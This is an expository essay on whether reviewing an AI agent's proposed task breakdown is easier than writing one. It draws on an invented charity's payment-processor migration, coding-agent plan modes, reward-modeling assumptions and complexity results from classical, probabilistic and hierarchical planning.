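# Whether judging a proposed task breakdown is easier than producing one

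## The argument that approving a plan can replace writing one

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a person or organisation, called its principal. It reads files, runs code and uses websites and other tools until it finishes or a person stops it. A principal can give an agent a broad goal and leave the rest to it, or delegate narrowly by handing over small pieces of work that each have a clear end. Narrow delegation leaves the agent less to guess at, but somebody first has to divide the goal into subtasks, put them in order and work out which depend on which. The result is a task decomposition, or breakdown. A breakdown that someone puts forward for execution is a plan.

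Makers of coding agents openly ask their users to do this work. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, advises users to split complex work into smaller, focused steps because these are easier for Codex to test and for the user to review. OpenAI's later *Best practices* adds that a good request states the goal, the relevant files and documents, the constraints, and what must be true before the work is finished. An example in GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) shows why this detail helps. A bare request to add photo sharing to an app leaves potentially thousands of requirements unstated. The model has to guess at them, and the user often discovers the wrong guesses only deep into the implementation.

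The specification burden is the time and expertise that a principal spends on all this. It is smaller for a programmer who delegates programming, and already knows how the work divides, than for someone who delegates because they do not know the field. The latter must learn part of the field before they can name the steps, which removes much of the reason for delegating.

A common reply is that the AI can propose the steps and the person need only approve them. OpenAI's guide to prompting moves straight from the burden to the reply: users who are not sure how to split a task up should ask Codex to propose a plan. Behind the reply stands a general belief, the generation–verification asymmetry, that checking a solution takes less effort or skill than finding it. Written out, the argument has four premises:

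1. The AI can draft a breakdown of the goal.
2. Judging that draft takes the principal less time than writing a breakdown would.
3. Judging it takes less expertise than writing one would.
4. The errors that slip past the principal are tolerable.

If all four hold, the principal can approve a plan instead of writing one and still control the work with much less effort.

The consequences depend on which premise fails. If reviewing a plan took as long as writing one, nobody would gain by reviewing instead. If it took as much expertise, a busy expert would still save time, but a principal who could not have written the plan would be approving something they could not judge. How much error is tolerable depends on the task, and a bad plan can be worse than none. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a study of how people plan with coding agents, cites an analysis by Liu and colleagues of 16,991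 runs of programming agents, in which agents with poor plans did worse than agents with no explicit plan.

Human approval adds little if the AI's plans are nearly always sound, and if the plans often contain flaws, the value of approval depends on whether the reviewer notices them.

### A plan that reads well

Suppose that a membership charity collects monthly donations by card and wants to change its payment processor, the company that charges the cards. The charity is invented; the rules it runs into are real. Its manager asks an AI for a plan and receives five steps:

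1. Choose a new provider.
2. Export the member list.
3. Import the list into the new system.
4. Close the old account.
5. Tell the members.

Nothing in this plan looks wrong, but the recurring donations would stop at the fourth step because the old processor has the card numbers and the member list does not. A customer leaving the processor Stripe can download ordinary records such as payment history, but Stripe has to arrange a secure transfer of full card numbers to the new processor. According to Stripe's *Request a payment data export*, the company may send card data only to a processor that complies with Level 1 of PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Square's *Export card on file data to third-party payment processors* contains the same restriction.

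The transfer also takes time. When a business moves to Stripe, its previous processor encrypts the card data and uploads it to a server that Stripe sets up. Stripe warns that the previous processor may need a few days to several months to produce the final export, after which the import typically takes up to ten business days. Until the import is finished, the old account has to keep charging existing donors. *Import your recurring donations from another payment processor*, by the donation platform GivingFuel, tells organisations to leave donations running at their current processor until GivingFuel tells them to stop.

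Even transferring the cards is not enough, because the instruction to charge a donor every month is a separate record, called a subscription, and Stripe does not import subscriptions along with the cards. PayPal's *Data Migration*, which covers its Braintree service, tells incoming customers to recreate their subscriptions after the migration. The charity must then cancel each old subscription as soon as the new one becomes active, or it will bill the donor twice.

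If the manager approves the five steps as they stand, the new processor will have names and addresses but no way to charge anyone. Stripe promises a departing customer continued access to account data only if the customer does not close or delete the account. The charity would probably have to ask every donor to enter their card details again, and some would not bother. A sound plan would therefore transfer the cards, set up the new subscriptions and ideally complete a first successful charge before closing anything.

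### Less time, less expertise, fewer mistakes

"Easier" can mean that a job takes less time, requires less expertise, or results in fewer mistakes. Reviewing the charity's plan takes less time than writing it, since the manager can read the five lines in well under a minute. But noticing what is missing requires a piece of knowledge about card processing that is not in the plan. Whether approval leads to fewer mistakes depends on what the reviewed plan is compared with. It may contain fewer flaws than the AI's raw draft but more than a plan by somebody who has moved a charity between processors before.

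A task can take a lot of time without needing much expertise, or the reverse. Checking a thousand expense claims against their receipts can fill a day but requires little more than reading and adding. An experienced structural engineer may take only a minute to reject a drawing that took someone else a week, but needs at least as much expertise as the person who drew it.

Evidence that judging a plan is easier than writing one in one sense is therefore weak evidence that it is easier in another. If an experiment showed that people approve plans much faster than they write them, that would support the premise about time, but the result would be just as consistent with people barely reading the plans. Good reviews by specialists would show that review can work, but not that a principal without their knowledge could also review well.

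### An assumption from 2018

AI safety researchers relied on the asymmetry well before coding agents were common. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed a way to train agents for tasks that have no ready-made score. A user gives feedback on what an agent does. A second model, the reward model, learns from that feedback what the user wants, and the agent learns by trial and error to score highly on it. The user doesn't have to demonstrate the task or work out which of the agent's actions led to a good result, and "only has to evaluate outcomes". The agent works out how to achieve them. Plan approval divides the work in much the same way.

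The proposal depends on the assumption that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Leike and colleagues allow "easier" to mean less labour, less effort, fewer insights, or lower difficulty in the formal computer-science sense. Labour is close to time and insights are closer to expertise, but the list does not include mistakes. The paper concludes that users could train agents to do tasks the users could not do themselves. That follows only if evaluating takes less expertise. If it merely took less labour, it would help users who could have done the task anyway.

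Leike and colleagues named an exception, tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. A person who asks whether a bridge is safe and hears only "yes" has no reasoning to inspect and must more or less answer the question again to check the answer. Leike and colleagues thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation, since judging an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

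The 2018 assumption is about judging "outcomes", but a plan has to be approved before there are any. The charity's manager could judge the outcome of the move from next month's bank statement without knowing anything about card processing. To judge the five steps beforehand, the manager would have to predict what that statement will show. The assumption could therefore be entirely right and still not establish that a person can judge a plan. Anyone who uses it to support plan approval also has to argue that flaws are about as visible in a plan as in its results, and in the charity's case they are not.

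Leike later generalized the idea in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, arguing that many methods of supervising AI share the theme that evaluation should be easier than generation, so a human who evaluates has the easier job. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike extended the claim to academic research, including alignment research.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) applied the idea directly to plans in *Plan-Then-Execute*, which studied an agent that writes a step-by-step plan and then carries it out, for everyday errands such as booking flights and making credit card payments. They expected that separating planning from execution would give people an overview of what the agent was about to do, and they hoped that working from a draft would take less effort than producing a reliable plan from scratch. They drew on research that had paired language models with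 a "sound planner", a program that returns only valid plans and can use a model's draft as a starting point. They suggested that a human could take the planner's place, though that is a demanding role for someone who wanted help with planning.

Software engineers had an older reason to welcome approving text instead of writing it. As Felder and colleagues recount, systems for recording the reasons behind design decisions often failed because one person had to write the reasons down while the benefit went to later readers. With a language model, a person can verify a drafted rationale instead of writing it. Felder and colleagues add that verification also takes effort, since readers of generated text must keep track of how well they understand it and how far to trust it.

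### Approval as a product feature

Several widely used coding agents now have a plan mode, in which the agent studies the material and writes a plan but makes no changes until the user approves. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, explains that the open-source agent OpenDev enforces this by giving the model only reading tools in plan mode and adding writing tools in normal mode. Felder and colleagues describe a typical case, in which an agent asked for a new user interface component reads related files to find where the component belongs, traces how data moves between the interface and the rest of the system, and then specifies which files it intends to modify and how.

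Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pauses at this point. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can approve the plan and let the agent proceed in "auto mode", approve it but review each edit by hand, or keep planning and say what to change. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. In auto mode, a second model rather than the user reviews the agent's actions as it works, so the plan may be the last thing the user looks at before the finished work.

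OpenAI recommends Codex's plan mode for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe well. *Plan Mode*, the documentation for the rival tool Cursor, recommends planning for unclear requirements and for changes that touch many files, and treats it as unnecessary for quick or familiar jobs. It adds that the hard part is often deciding what change to make. So both companies recommend plan mode when users may be least able to say what the steps should be. A draft saves the most time in those cases, but the argument also depends most on the premise about expertise there. Both tools ask clarifying questions before they write the plan, which should help, though only with matters the questions cover. The charity would have avoided its problem if one of those questions had been about where the card numbers are stored.

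GitHub's Spec Kit, a free toolkit that works with many coding agents, has the user approve several documents in turn. GitHub describes the division of labour this way: "The AI generates the artifacts; you ensure they're right." The user describes what to build and why, and the agent writes a specification. The user then names the technologies and constraints, and the agent writes a technical plan. The agent splits the plan into small tasks and carries them out. Each phase produces a document that is used in the next, and the user should validate it before moving on.

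Ensuring that they are right includes asking whether the plan accounts for real-world constraints and whether the AI has left anything out or missed any edge cases. The charity's missing card transfer is one such omission. GitHub also concedes that an organisation's requirements are often in someone's head, in a wiki that nobody reads or in chat messages that nobody can find again. It proposes putting them into the specification and the plan, where the agent can use them. Somebody who knows the requirements still has to do that, so part of the work of specification returns.

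Amazon's coding tool Kiro has a similar sequence. As the company explains in Kiro's *Specs*, the tool writes separate files for the requirements, the design and the tasks. Once the user has confirmed the requirements and Kiro has generated the design, the user is meant to review the technical approach, validate the choice of technologies and confirm that the design is feasible. It is reasonable for a tool for engineers to require these judgements, but a charity manager could approve the design without being able to make any of them. For features that the user already understands well, Kiro offers Quick Spec, which generates all three files without stopping for approval.

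## When checking a plan takes less computation than finding one

Leike and colleagues allowed "easier" to mean several things, including lower computational complexity. In that sense, the claim that checking a plan is easier than finding one is exact enough to prove or refute, because it compares the number of steps a computer needs for each.

### Problems that come with a quick check

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed list in a moment by looking up each of the 44,850 pairs. Finding such a list is much harder, because there are far too many groups of 300 to try them all and nobody knows a significantly faster method.

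Computer scientists describe a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the input size, n. Growth like n² or n³ is polynomial, and growth like 2ⁿ is exponential. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. The list of 300 names is a certificate for the answer "yes, there is such a group".

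Every problem in P is also in NP, since a program that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need a certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem with a quick check also has a quick solution, and it remains open. Fortnow believes the answer is no but doesn't expect to live to see a proof. The friends problem is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Tens of thousands of other problems are also NP-complete.

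Many researchers assumed a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that any method for solving 3-SAT needs a number of steps exponential in n in the worst case. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions on n yes-or-no variables can all hold at once. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so the gap between checking and finding a solution to 3-SAT is smaller than many had presumed. Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. The algorithm also doesn't narrow the gap in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

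The intuition that checking is easier than finding comes largely from problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that can be checked quickly. If P ≠ NP, some of these problems are hard to solve, but it doesn't follow that problems in general are easy to check. Anyone who wants to apply the result to plans must first show that plans can be checked quickly. Even within NP, a quick check is guaranteed only for "yes" answers. For example, nobody knows a short proof that Facebook has no group of 300 mutual friends.

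### Simulating a plan step by step

Checking a plan is quick in classical planning, the simplest formal theory of planning. The theory describes the world as a list of facts, and a state is a record of which ones are true. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can be taken, and effects, the facts it changes. As Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, a plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is taken. The plan solves the problem if the last state is the goal.

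The charity's move to a new payment processor fits this form. At the start, four statements are false: the new account is open, the cards are at the new processor, the new subscriptions are active, and the old account is closed. The goal is to make the last two true.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open new account | none | New account is open |
| Transfer cards | New account is open; old account is not closed | Cards are at new processor |
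| Create subscriptions | Cards are at new processor | New subscriptions are active |
| Close old account | none | Old account is closed |

To check a plan, a program starts from the initial state and takes the actions in order, checking the preconditions before each one and updating the facts afterwards. The sequence "open, transfer, create, close" passes every test and reaches the goal. The AI's five-step plan opens the new account and closes the old one, and its other three steps (exporting the list, importing it and telling the members) change none of the four facts. The program rejects this plan because it ends with no active subscriptions. Closing the old account also makes the transfer impossible. The program can detect this from the preconditions alone, because whoever wrote the table used their understanding of card processing to write them.

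Searching for a plan can take far more work than checking one. If there are 20 possible actions and the plan has 10 steps, there are 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³. A computer that tried a million sequences a second would need about four months to try them all, whereas checking one sequence takes 10 steps. Adding an eleventh step to the plan would lengthen the search to more than six years but add only one step to the check.

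A planner could avoid trying every sequence by keeping a record of the states it had already reached. The charity's four facts allow only 16 states, but 100 facts allow about 10³⁰, and no known method avoids this kind of explosion in every case. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, harder problems too. Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

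Little memory is enough because a program can search for a halfway point. To find out whether a plan of a million steps exists, it tries each possible middle state and checks each half the same way. After about 20 halvings, the halves are single steps. The program stores only about 20 states at a time, though it may run for an extremely long time.

A plan can be so long that checking it also takes a long time. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) notes that the shortest plan for d disks has 2ᵈ − 1 moves. For twenty disks, a checker would have to go through at least 1,048,575 moves, although each one is trivial to check.

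These puzzles need long plans because the player must keep undoing earlier moves. Bylander showed that if actions can make facts true but never false, the shortest plan has no more steps than there are facts, since every useful step makes at least one more fact true. The charity's table is of this type. Such problems are in NP, with a short plan serving as the certificate. Finding the plan is still NP-complete, because making one fact true can block another action, as closing the old account blocks the transfer.

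A good breakdown can also shorten the check. To move 20 disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a player can move the top 19 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the 19 on top of it. The player can move the 19 by the same three steps, with a smaller number each time. Giménez and Jonsson use this idea in *The Complexity of Planning Problems With Simple Causal Graphs* (2011). For certain problems with exponentially long plans, their algorithm quickly produces a set of macros, which are named sequences of actions that can contain other macros. A checker can work out each macro's preconditions and effects once, then treat it as a single action.

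Simulating a plan can give a reviewer good evidence that it works, but it can't show whether a shorter plan exists. Bylander found a class of problems, in which each action has one positive precondition and one positive effect, where a program can quickly decide whether any plan exists, but deciding whether one exists with at most k steps is NP-complete.

These results all describe the worst case, which may be much harder than the problems a planner meets in practice. Fortnow notes that even if P differs from NP, existing programs could still work well on the problems people care about. He remarks in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that fewer and fewer real-world problems would still need a proof of P = NP. If so, the gap between finding and checking is often smaller in practice than in theory. A principal who delegates planning doesn't do the search anyway and only needs enough computation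 to check the plan. How much is enough depends on the kind of plan.

### Uncertain outcomes and open orderings

Real actions can fail. For instance, some donors' cards will have expired by the time the new processor charges them. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, studied problems in which an action leads to different states with known probabilities. A plan is good enough if its probability of reaching the goal exceeds a required threshold.

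The paper's example is building a sand castle. An attempt to dig a moat succeeds half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 with a moat and 1/4 without one. Suppose the plan is to try the moat twice and then build. Two attempts produce a moat with probability 3/4, so the castle gets built with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. To calculate this, the checker has to track two possible states (moat and no moat) instead of one. With 20 uncertain yes-or-no facts, there could be more than a million states.

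If a planner writes out every state in full, a program can still evaluate a fixed sequence of actions in polynomial time. A practical description lists facts and leaves the states implicit, which makes the evaluation PP-complete. PP is a class of counting problems, such as deciding whether more than half of all possible settings of some variables satisfy a formula. Since PP contains NP, a polynomial-time check of such plans would imply P = NP.

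The difficulty lies in deciding exactly whether the plan's probability of success exceeds the threshold. A reviewer can instead estimate that probability with a program that simulates the plan 10,000 times with random outcomes. The estimate will usually be within one percentage point, which is accurate enough for a charity. Finding a good plan is harder than checking one. Littman and colleagues proved that it is complete for NPᴾᴾ, the class of problems that a program could solve by guessing an answer and then checking it with a PP computation.

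For plans with loops, such as "repeat this until it works", evaluating a plan and deciding whether a good one exists are in the same complexity class. Both are PSPACE-complete, even when every outcome is certain. A one-line plan can take exponentially many steps to run, so a short plan isn't always quick to check. Random simulation doesn't help either, because a single run may be too long to finish.

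The table compares Bylander's results with those of Littman and colleagues. In the last row, the plan leaves the order of some steps open, its value is the average over all permitted orders, and the description lists every state.

| Kind of plan | Checking a given plan | Deciding whether a good enough plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Certain outcomes, fixed sequence | Polynomial in the plan's length | PSPACE-complete |
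| Uncertain outcomes, fixed sequence | PP-complete | NPᴾᴾ-complete |
| Uncertain outcomes, with loops | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Uncertain outcomes, order partly open | PP-complete | NP-complete |

In the last row, checking is probably harder than finding. A plan that allows ten steps in any order has 3,628,800 possible sequences, and the checker has to average over all of them. At least one sequence must be as good as the average, so if the flexible plan is good enough, some fixed sequence is too. A fixed sequence is easy to evaluate when every state is listed. The planner can therefore search only fixed sequences, but a reviewer has to check whatever plan arrives.

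If the plan must instead be good enough in every permitted order, one bad order is enough to reject it, and anyone shown that order can confirm the problem quickly. To approve the plan, a checker must rule out a bad order among millions. Littman and colleagues place this check in co-NP, the counterpart of NP in which a "no" answer has a short certificate but a "yes" answer may not.

### Reconstructing the breakdown

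The theory closest to task decomposition is hierarchical task network planning, which uses prewritten methods to split a task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones, until only actions remain. A task may have several methods. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024), for example, mentions an agent that can climb the stairs or take the elevator.

Checking a plan here means deciding whether a given sequence of actions could have come from the given tasks. This problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. It is still NP-hard when the tasks are already fully broken down into several separate chains of actions.

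The difficulty comes from not knowing which steps belong to which procedure. Suppose an assistant follows a different fixed procedure for each of 30 clients, switching between them all day, and the log lists only "call, email, call, invoice" and so on, without names. To confirm that the assistant followed every procedure, a reader has to work out which entry belongs to which client, and the number of possible assignments grows exponentially with the length of the log. If each entry includes the client's name, the reader can check the log in one pass by keeping track of the current step in each procedure.

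A plan is easy to check if the planner supplies the breakdown along with the actions, provided that the breakdown is not enormously longer than the plan. The reviewer only has to confirm that each split follows an allowed method, that the order is right and that the preconditions hold. The NP-hardness result applies to reviewers who receive only a list of actions and must reconstruct the breakdown, so it is no argument against approving breakdowns. Finding a hierarchical plan is harder than checking one in either case. Without restrictions, no program can always decide whether such a plan exists, though *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) lists restrictions that make the question decidable, such as a fixed order for all subtasks.

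But this quick check shows only that the planner used allowed methods. If the library of methods listed the charity's five steps as a way to change processors, the plan would pass. A language model usually writes its own methods, so the reviewer has to judge whether completing the subtasks would complete the task, often before anyone has worked out the subtasks.

### Sending back whatever is hard to check

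Outside NP, checking a solution can be impossible. It is easy to write a program that eventually halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Verification is therefore not always easier than generation, though it could still be easier for problems that have an easy check.

The comparison is arguably unfair, because the producer can choose one convenient program while the checker has to handle every program anyone could write. In practice, a reviewer can reject a program with complicated loops and ask for one that obviously halts, or for a proof that this one does. For example, a program without loops or recursion always halts, and it is easy to check that it has neither.

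This reply works for several of the hard cases above. A reviewer can ask for a fixed sequence if the plan leaves the ordering open, or ask which subtask each action belongs to if the plan is a bare list of actions. In both cases the reviewer can tell from the plan's form, without understanding its content, that it is hard to check.

However, a reviewer who asks for another plan will sometimes reject a sound one, and an easily checked substitute may be slower or more expensive, or may not exist. A bank could insist on software without loops, for example, but little software would meet that requirement. How often this matters depends on the work and can't be determined from the theorems.

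A more serious problem is that the reviewer has to notice that a plan is hard to check. The charity's plan has five plain steps in a fixed order, with no loops, so a manager who sent back everything confusing would have approved it. The same problem can arise in the halting example, since a program can look certain to halt but contain a subtle error that keeps it running. Someone who points to the error can usually convince the reviewer quickly, but after fixing it, the reviewer still doesn't know whether there are others.

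In theory, deciding whether a good plan exists never takes more work than finding one, because someone who can solve the problem can ignore the proposed plan and produce another. A programmer who distrusts an agent's plan can write a replacement, but this fallback doesn't help a principal who asked for a plan because they could not write one.

### An explicit goal and a correct model

All the theorems about planning assume that the checker has an explicit goal and a correct description of the starting state and of what every action does. Checking a plan is not easy without this information. Bylander emphasizes that finding a plan is very hard even when all of it is known.

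Suppose the charity's manager had written the table of actions. The manager didn't know that the member list lacks the card numbers, and might have written that importing the list allows the new processor to charge donors. A program would then have simulated the AI's five steps just as quickly, but wrongly concluded that they reach the goal and approved them.

The more careful table above is still incomplete because it contains no facts about the old subscriptions. A plan that creates the new subscriptions, waits a month to see the first payments arrive and then closes the old account would pass the check, even though both processors would charge the donors during that month. The goal requires active subscriptions and a closed account but doesn't rule out double payments, so running the simulation again would not reveal the mistake.

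A principal rarely has a goal and a model complete enough to rule out such surprises. Writing down a goal and model that complete would take much of the time and expertise that approving a plan was supposed to save.

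## Why a breakdown into unsolved subtasks is hard to check

A program could simulate the charity's plans because a table described what each action does. A breakdown from an AI usually comes without such a table. Its subtasks are larger pieces of work, such as "set up the recurring donations in the new system", and nobody has worked out how to do them yet, so there are no actions to simulate. The reviewer has to judge whether each subtask can be done and whether the ways of doing them will fit together in one plan.

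### Plans that leave out details

Some planning programs work in a similar order, first solving a simplified version of the problem and then filling in the details, a step called refinement. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, give the example of a robot that has to go through a closed door into another room and leave the door closed. If the planner ignores whether the door is open, the abstract plan has one step, "go through the door". To refine it, the planner inserts "open the door" before that step and "close the door" after it.

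Now suppose there is a second door, which is locked, and the robot has no key. A planner that ignores the state of the doors will find two one-step plans that look equally good, but it can refine only one of them. If it picks the locked door, the problem shows up only when it tries to fill in the details, and it then has to go back and change the abstract plan.

This can't happen in the original version with one door. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, named the property that makes the difference. A set of abstraction levels has the downward refinement property if, whenever a detailed solution exists, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a detailed one without revising the abstract level. Russell (2012), in *Life*, a talk on hierarchical planning, called the property the "Holy Grail" of the field because a planner that has it can commit to an abstract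 plan and never have to revise it.

A person who approves a breakdown makes the same commitment, which is safe only if the property holds. Bacchus and Yang call the property "a strong requirement that is not often met in practice". *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), which describes a widely known planner, also states that one can rarely guarantee the property in actual planning problems.

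An abstraction that only ignores details is more reliable for showing that a problem has no solution than for showing that it has one. Removing the details from a working plan leaves a valid abstract plan, so if no abstract plan reaches the goal, no detailed plan does either. Other kinds of abstraction lack even this guarantee. According to *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* (2016), simplifying a solvable problem can produce a model with no solution, or one whose solutions nobody can execute.

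### When refinement fails

Bacchus and Yang built a probabilistic model of what happens without the downward refinement property. Each plan has B possible versions at the next level of detail, and each plan can be refined to the next level with probability p, independently of the others. The property holds when p = 1.

A plan leads to something executable if it is refinable and at least one of its B versions also leads to something executable. Write sᵢ for the chance that this happens when there are i levels of detail below the plan. Then s₁ = p, and for more levels

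sᵢ = p × (1 − (1 − sᵢ₋₁)ᴮ).

With p = 1/2 and B = 2, the chance is 0.5 with one level below the plan, about 0.38 with two, 0.30 with three and 0.26 with four. With B = 10, the chance stays very close to 0.5 at any depth, because an agent with ten ways of working out a plan can nearly always get round a problem lower down. Half of the top-level plans are still dead ends, and in the model they look just like the others until somebody tries to refine them.

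In this model, dead ends take longest to find when p is in the middle range. If p is very low, nearly every bad plan fails at once, and if p is close to 1, there are few bad plans. In between, many plans survive several rounds of refinement before they fail, and each extra level multiplies the work on dead ends by about pB, which is a factor of five when p = 1/2 and B = 10. Bacchus and Yang found that p usually falls in this middle range in practice. A breakdown with a fair chance of success is therefore harder to rule out than one with almost no chance.

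They also compared hierarchies with the same probabilities in a different order. Planners typically did better when the levels at which refinement was most likely to fail came first, because they wasted less effort on plans that failed near the end. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who can't have the whole breakdown worked out should ask the agent to start with the subtask most likely to be impossible.

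A planning program that reaches a dead end loses only computing time, but an agent carrying out an approved breakdown may reach one after a step that nobody can undo, such as closing the charity's old account.

### Subtasks that are feasible on their own

Suppose a breakdown has six subtasks, each feasible with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all six are feasible is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. If each is feasible with probability 0.90, that chance drops to about 0.53. A reviewer who looks at the subtasks one by one could find each very likely to work and approve a plan that fails nearly half the time. For the whole plan to reach 0.95, each subtask would need a probability of about 0.991.

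Real subtasks are rarely independent. Suppose each of six subtasks has a 0.95 chance of success. If they all depend only on one supplier's consent, they succeed or fail together, and the whole plan also has a 0.95 chance. If no two can fail together, their 0.05 chances of failure add up to 0.30, and the plan's chance of success is 0.70. The plan's chance can therefore be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.95, depending on how the subtasks are related. For six subtasks at 0.90, the range is 0.40 to 0.90.

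These ranges assume that each number is the chance that the subtask will work as part of this particular plan. A reviewer who considers a subtask on its own estimates a different probability. In *Hierarchical Planning for Mobile Manipulation*, Wolfe, Marthi and Russell describe a one-armed robot that has to move a cookbook from the counter to a shelf and a remote control from the shelf to the coffee table. Each subtask is certain to be feasible by itself, so multiplying the probabilities gives 1. But if the robot puts the book away first, the book blocks the remote control and the plan fails.

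The conflict depends on exactly where the book will stand, which the two-line plan doesn't specify. Wolfe and colleagues built a planner for such tidying jobs that accounts for these details. Because it lacks the downward refinement property, it has to refine a high-level plan down to motor commands to learn whether the plan is feasible, and it becomes far too slow with more than about five objects.

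Interactions also make the missing details harder to fill in. Suppose an agent has 10 options at each step and each subtask takes three steps. It can solve six independent subtasks by trying at most 6 × 10³ = 6,000 sequences. If two subtasks interact, it may have to solve them together, trying up to 10⁶ sequences for that pair alone. If all six interact, it may have to try up to 10¹⁸. Bacchus and Yang concluded that the most important feature of an abstraction is whether it splits a problem into smaller, independent parts. A list of subtasks doesn't show whether they are independent, because two that look unrelated may need the same employee in the same week.

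### What a step can achieve at best and at worst

People still commit to abstract plans all the time. Wolfe and colleagues point out that nobody works out the muscle movements before deciding to take out the trash. Such a plan is safe because the person knows from experience what the step achieves and under what conditions. A reviewer could approve a breakdown in the same way if each subtask came with a true statement of what it requires and what it achieves.

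Planning theorists have made this idea precise. In the framework that *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) adopts, an abstraction is sound only if every high-level plan that succeeds in the abstract model has a detailed version that an agent can execute and that achieves the corresponding result. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) explains that with such an abstraction, the agent can refine the steps one at a time, independently, without backtracking. Russell reported a theorem to the same effect, which Marthi, Russell and Wolfe proved in 2007. If the statements about high-level actions are true, the downward refinement property always holds. The difficulty, he said, is how to make true statements about the effects of such actions.

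A breakdown into unsolved subtasks is hard to check because a high-level action can have several outcomes, depending on how the agent carries it out. In Russell's example, a traveller who goes to San Francisco airport is certainly at the airport afterwards. The traveller's car may be there too, or it may still be at home if they took the train.

Marthi, Russell and Wolfe proposed describing an action by the set of all states the agent could reach by carrying it out in one way or another. They called this "angelic semantics" because the agent can choose an outcome that suits its goal, as a helpful angel would. The exact set is often too complicated to write down, so they bounded it from both sides. An optimistic description includes every state the action could lead to, and perhaps some it couldn't. A pessimistic description includes only states the agent can definitely reach, and perhaps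 not all of them.

A program chains these descriptions step by step to get an optimistic set and a pessimistic set at the end of the plan. If the goal is outside the optimistic set, no way of carrying out the plan can work, and the program rejects it. If the goal is in the pessimistic set, some way of carrying out the plan is sure to work, and the program can accept it without knowing the details. If the goal is in the optimistic set but not the pessimistic one, the plan is still undecided, and the program has to refine it.

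Russell illustrated this with a robot gripper that moves blocks around a small warehouse and can turn round only in the top row. The optimistic description of "navigate to this square" states that the gripper will be on that square, facing either way. The pessimistic description guarantees the same, but only if the square and the whole top row are free. If there is a block in the top row, the gripper may still be able to get there, but the program has to work out the route to find out. When the descriptions are enough to decide whether a plan works, they save a great deal of work. On one problem that needed a 90-step plan, planners without them had not finished after 10,000 seconds.

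The method relies on the agent's freedom to choose, for example between driving and taking the train. But the agent can't choose whether a donor's card has expired or how many weeks the old processor will take to produce an export. Russell wrote that, for most realistic problems, the theory would have to cover uncertain outcomes and incomplete information, among other things. A description of a step that depends on other people would have to assume that they may respond badly.

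### Checking the statements themselves

All this means the reviewer has to check the statements about the plan's steps instead of the plan itself. Olz and Bercher (2023) remark in *Can They Come Together?* that Marthi and colleagues did not explain how to come up with their sets of reachable states or how to verify them.

In the most common planning languages, a compound task (one that the planner still has to break down) is just a name. Other languages let the author give it preconditions and effects, as if it were an ordinary action. *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues, 2016) surveys the rules that researchers had proposed for keeping these preconditions and effects consistent with the task's breakdown. Its example is the task of moving an object, which breaks down into picking it up and putting it down.

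The weakest rule requires only that every effect stated for the compound task is also an effect of some subtask. Picking up an object has the effect that the hand is holding it, and putting it down has the effect that the hand is open. An author could list both as effects of "move the object" and satisfy the rule, although the two are never true at once. Bercher, Lin and Alford confirm in *Tight Bounds for Hybrid Planning* that the effects stated for a compound task may hold only at different times and may even exclude each other. Similarly, a project plan could have both "site online" and "old server wiped" ticked off at the end of the phase "migrate the website", even if wiping the server took the site offline again.

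A stricter rule in the survey requires that if the subtasks can run from a permitted starting state, they end in a state where all the stated effects hold. Even this is not enough when some subtasks are compound, because they may have effects that nobody listed. A subtask called "tidy up the old system" might include closing the account. Automatic checks of this kind can still catch an author's mistakes, which Bercher, Höller and colleagues see as one of their main uses.

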